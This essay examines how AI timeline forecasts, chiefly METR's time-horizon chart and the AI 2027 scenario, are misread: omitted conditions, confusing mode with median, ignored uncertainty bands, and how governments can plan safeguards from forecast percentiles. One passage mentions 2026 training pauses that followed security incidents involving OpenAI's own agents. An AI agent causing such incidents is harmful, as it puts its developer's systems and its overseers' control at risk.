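Forecasters sometimes state a projection without its condition. Lifland and colleagues titled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but the title omits both the assumption and the range.

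To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, a forecaster has to put a probability on a slowdown and average the two cases, as in the earlier mixture of trends. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027 if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut this figure to 10%. The prediction for the same date is then $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1$, or 38%.

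The uncertainty band is just as easy to miss. Lee had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's chart to see its interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said that he and his colleagues "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy. In METR's list of cautions, the author says he has no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

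News reports often leave out the success rate too. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, describes the horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", but METR defines it as the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that AI is getting "twice as good" about every seven months, but the success rate on any single task less than doubles in that time. With METR's success curve and a $\beta$ of 1, a model whose horizon grows from one hour to two improves from 33% to 50% success on a two-hour task, and from 86% to 92% on a ten-minute task.

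Readers also apply the projection to other kinds of work. It covers only software tasks, but many people thought METR's paper predicted that within five years an AI would be able to do anything a person can do remotely in a month. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that such an AI could automate much of the economy.

Sceptics have misread METR's evidence in the opposite direction, by treating a result about the tools of one period as permanent. In a 2025 trial, METR found that software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower. According to the Indian Express article, some people took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

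METR's staff drew much more cautious conclusions from the chart than many of its readers. When a New York Times reporter asked METR researchers how likely an intelligence explosion was to start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Thompson, a journalist who wrote about myths surrounding the chart, quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying people are reading too much into it in "a bunch of ways".

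She had made the remark to MIT Technology Review, which in February 2026 called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended that article as "particularly nuanced". Judging by the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine's article on the November update also emphasised what the chart leaves out. But the summary gives the original chart's doubling time for task length as four months, when it was seven. That error shortens the wait for five doublings from 35 months to 20. Readers need to know which version of the chart, and which years of data, a doubling time comes from.

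No model has yet designed new AI evaluations usefully, but the magazine reported that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This shows some improvement, but two ratings a year apart are too few to extend into a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

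### The year in the title of AI 2027

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wrote AI 2027 because it thought no good scenario played events all the way through. Readers still had some reason to treat it as a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 could almost pass for a history of the next four years.

When the group began writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2027. Before publication, further modelling moved his median to 2028, while Lifland's was 2031. By then, 2027 was only Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. The group disclosed this in a footnote but kept 2027 because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the scenario's implications.

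When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely date (the mode) comes before its median. As one reader pointed out, the gap can be especially large in a scenario built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step. Suppose the path to a milestone has six stages, each with a median length of four months and an 80% range from about 1.4 to 11 months. If the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, the most likely length of each stage is about 2.1 months, so a story made of the most likely steps ends after about 13 months. If the stages are also independent, the median for the whole path is about 31 months, so the story's end date is far too early to be a median, even though each step is reasonable.

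The press later confused the mode with the median. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, articles about the group's newer model in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's result at median settings. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when AI 2027 was published, so starting from 2027 added about a year to the apparent delay. The articles also presented the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings.

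The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or new mode prominently. It also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. One critic found it disingenuous to name a scenario after the most likely year when the medians were later. A defender replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the writers are open about it. That is a fair standard for a story, but a footnote does little to stop readers from taking the year in the title as a prediction.

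### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 date to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the date will pass without the event, and the forecast will have been self-defeating, because publishing it helped to prevent what it described. The forecast doesn't contradict their recommendation, since it describes what will happen if nobody slows down.

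The pauses of 2026 are not clear examples of this effect. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. Both followed security incidents involving the company's own agents, which could explain the pauses without any forecast.

A forecast can also help bring about its own outcome. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and later revised this to every two years. From the early 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require over about the next 15 years. Equipment makers, materials suppliers and chip designers could time their investments to the same schedule. A company that planned for slower progress risked falling behind its rivals.

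A trend that an industry has adopted as a target can look steady while the effort needed to sustain it grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The smooth curve did not show this increase, so a forecaster would have had to look at research effort to judge how long the industry could sustain the trend.

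METR's chart may have a weaker effect of the same kind. The Indian Express article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to continue the curve. These companies have no shared timetable like the chip industry's, and they would probably have spent much of the money without the chart. Companies that compete on a score may also raise it faster than they improve AI at other work.

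A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon could therefore lead governments to slow AI development and companies to race. Nobody has measured either effect, and it isn't clear which is larger.

### Why a slowdown does not refute the projection

If developers deliberately slow down and the projected date passes without AI reaching the threshold, the outcome neither confirms nor refutes a projection that assumed development at full speed. It gives little evidence about what would have happened without the slowdown.

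A forecaster can recover some of that evidence by recalculating the projected date with the slowdown included. In the working-month example, if all progress stopped for three months and then resumed at the old rate, the projected date would move from early September 2027 to early December. If AI reached the threshold in September 2028, the pause would explain three of the 12 months of delay, leaving nine for the forecaster to explain. A real pause might delay the threshold by less than its own length, since researchers could keep working on methods while training stopped.

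Without such a calculation, the condition can become an excuse for any miss. The August forecasts of Lifland and colleagues are especially easy to excuse this way because developers almost never go as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI's two-week pause arguably broke that condition within days of publication. The pause probably wouldn't count as a "substantial" slowdown under the November condition, so the November forecast is easier to test. A numerical limit would be better still, such as requiring that no leading company halt its largest training runs for more than two months in total.

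### Planning with the band instead of the median

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before an automated coder arrives, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Kokotajlo's August forecast puts the 10th percentile at January 2027, the median at November 2027 and the 90th percentile at April 2030. If $Q(p)$ is the date by which the forecast gives probability $p$ of arrival, $a$ is the chance of being ready in time and $L$ is the lead time, the latest starting date is

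$$t_{\text{start}}=Q(1-a)-L$$

A government that plans on the median has to start in November 2026 and has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. For a 90% chance, it has to finish by January 2027, so it needed to start in January 2026, seven months before Kokotajlo published the forecast. Starting on the day of publication would have given it a roughly 60% chance, if the probability rises evenly between the 10th percentile and the median.

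Choosing a different forecaster changes the 90% plan much less than the median plan. Lifland's median is January 2030, 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, but his 10th percentile is June 2027, only five months later. Halstead's 10th percentile is the same as Kokotajlo's. Under all three forecasts, a government that wants 90% assurance would have had to start in the first half of 2026, so it doesn't need to decide whose median is right.

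Acting early also has a cost. A safeguard finished in January 2027 would stand unused for ten months if the automated coder arrived at Kokotajlo's median, and for 39 months if it arrived at his 90th percentile. By then it might no longer suit the models, and the money could have gone to something more urgent. If each month of being early costs $c_e$ and each month of being late costs $c_l$, the cheapest plan on average is to finish when the probability of arrival reaches

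$$p=\frac{c_e}{c_e+c_l}$$

The government should aim for the median date only if being a month late does as much harm as being a month early. If being a month late does nine times as much harm, it should aim for the 10th percentile.

Waiting for a warning sign could avoid some of the cost of acting early. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. But a trigger has to come before the event by at least the time the safeguard takes to prepare. If "multiweek" means an 80-hour task at 50% success, the trend since 2023 reaches it in April 2027. A 12-month safeguard started then would be ready five months after Kokotajlo's median, so this trigger suits only measures that take a few months. For slower measures, the government could do the cheap design work now and wait for the trigger before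 starting the expensive part.

Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it fails when the crucial events come after 2027. The second fault is easy to overlook when a forecast has just moved earlier. For example, an agency that spends its whole budget on measures for 2027 may have nothing left for 2029.

### Whether to publish dates at all

Sarma and colleagues would rather ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures than when AI will arrive. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They also warn that the framing of a question can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone is defined the same way. A single date leaves out the range of outcomes, the effect of any action on them, and the estimate's sensitivity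 to framing.

Published dates can also damage the credibility of a warning. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will reach the threshold by the end of 2027, there is an even chance that the year will end without it. Readers who remember the date as a firm prediction will then discount the next forecast, even if nothing was wrong with the last one.

But withholding dates would not stop people from using them. METR publishes its time horizons, and anyone can extend a line through them in a few minutes, probably without an uncertainty band or a stated condition. Decisions about safeguards also imply dates even when nobody states them, because a five-year programme makes sense only if the threshold is likely to be at least five years away. Publishing a forecast also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. The AI Futures Project corrected its estimate of the speed-up from AI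 assistance because titotal could inspect the code.

It is better to publish dates in a form that is harder to misread. Forecasters often complain that readers ignore their caveats, but one critic replied that this depends on how they present the results, and that a title such as "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to miss. Sarma and colleagues suggest conditional forecasts, which show how the date changes under different levels of investment or different agreements between countries. A government considering a slowdown needs dates both with and without one.

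### What a published projection should state

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is a good example to follow. She named the indicator and the success rate, gave the current record and the period the trend was based on, and stated a median with two percentiles. This made it easy for her to see within two months that the forecast was probably too low, and for others to check how much she changed it.

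The table lists the minimum that any published projection should include, filled in for the working-month example. The last column shows how the date changes under another reasonable choice, or what goes wrong if the forecaster leaves the item out.

| Item | Working-month example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and version | 50% horizon of 167 hours on METR's January 2026 tasks, before the March correction | The older tasks give mid-March 2028 |
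| Data cutoff | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 gives mid-June 2027 |
| Fitting window | Record-setting models since 2023 | Other windows give early February 2027 or late July 2028 |
| Curve | Exponential, doubling every 131 days | Doublings that get 8% shorter or longer each time give June or December 2027 |
| Conditions | The trend continues and nobody deliberately slows down | A three-month halt gives early December 2027 |
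| Band | Median early September 2027, 80% band from mid-April 2027 to mid-March 2028 | The median alone looks like a deadline |
| Result that would change it | A best horizon below 40 or above 250 hours on 1 June 2027 | The forecaster could explain away any result |

The last row is calculated from the trend's value on that date, about 100 hours, and an 80% range that includes the error in measuring a new model. METR's January tasks can't measure horizons that long, so nobody could apply this check to the version of the indicator in the first row. To use the check, the forecaster would have to refit the trend on METR's November tasks and publish new limits before the June result is known.
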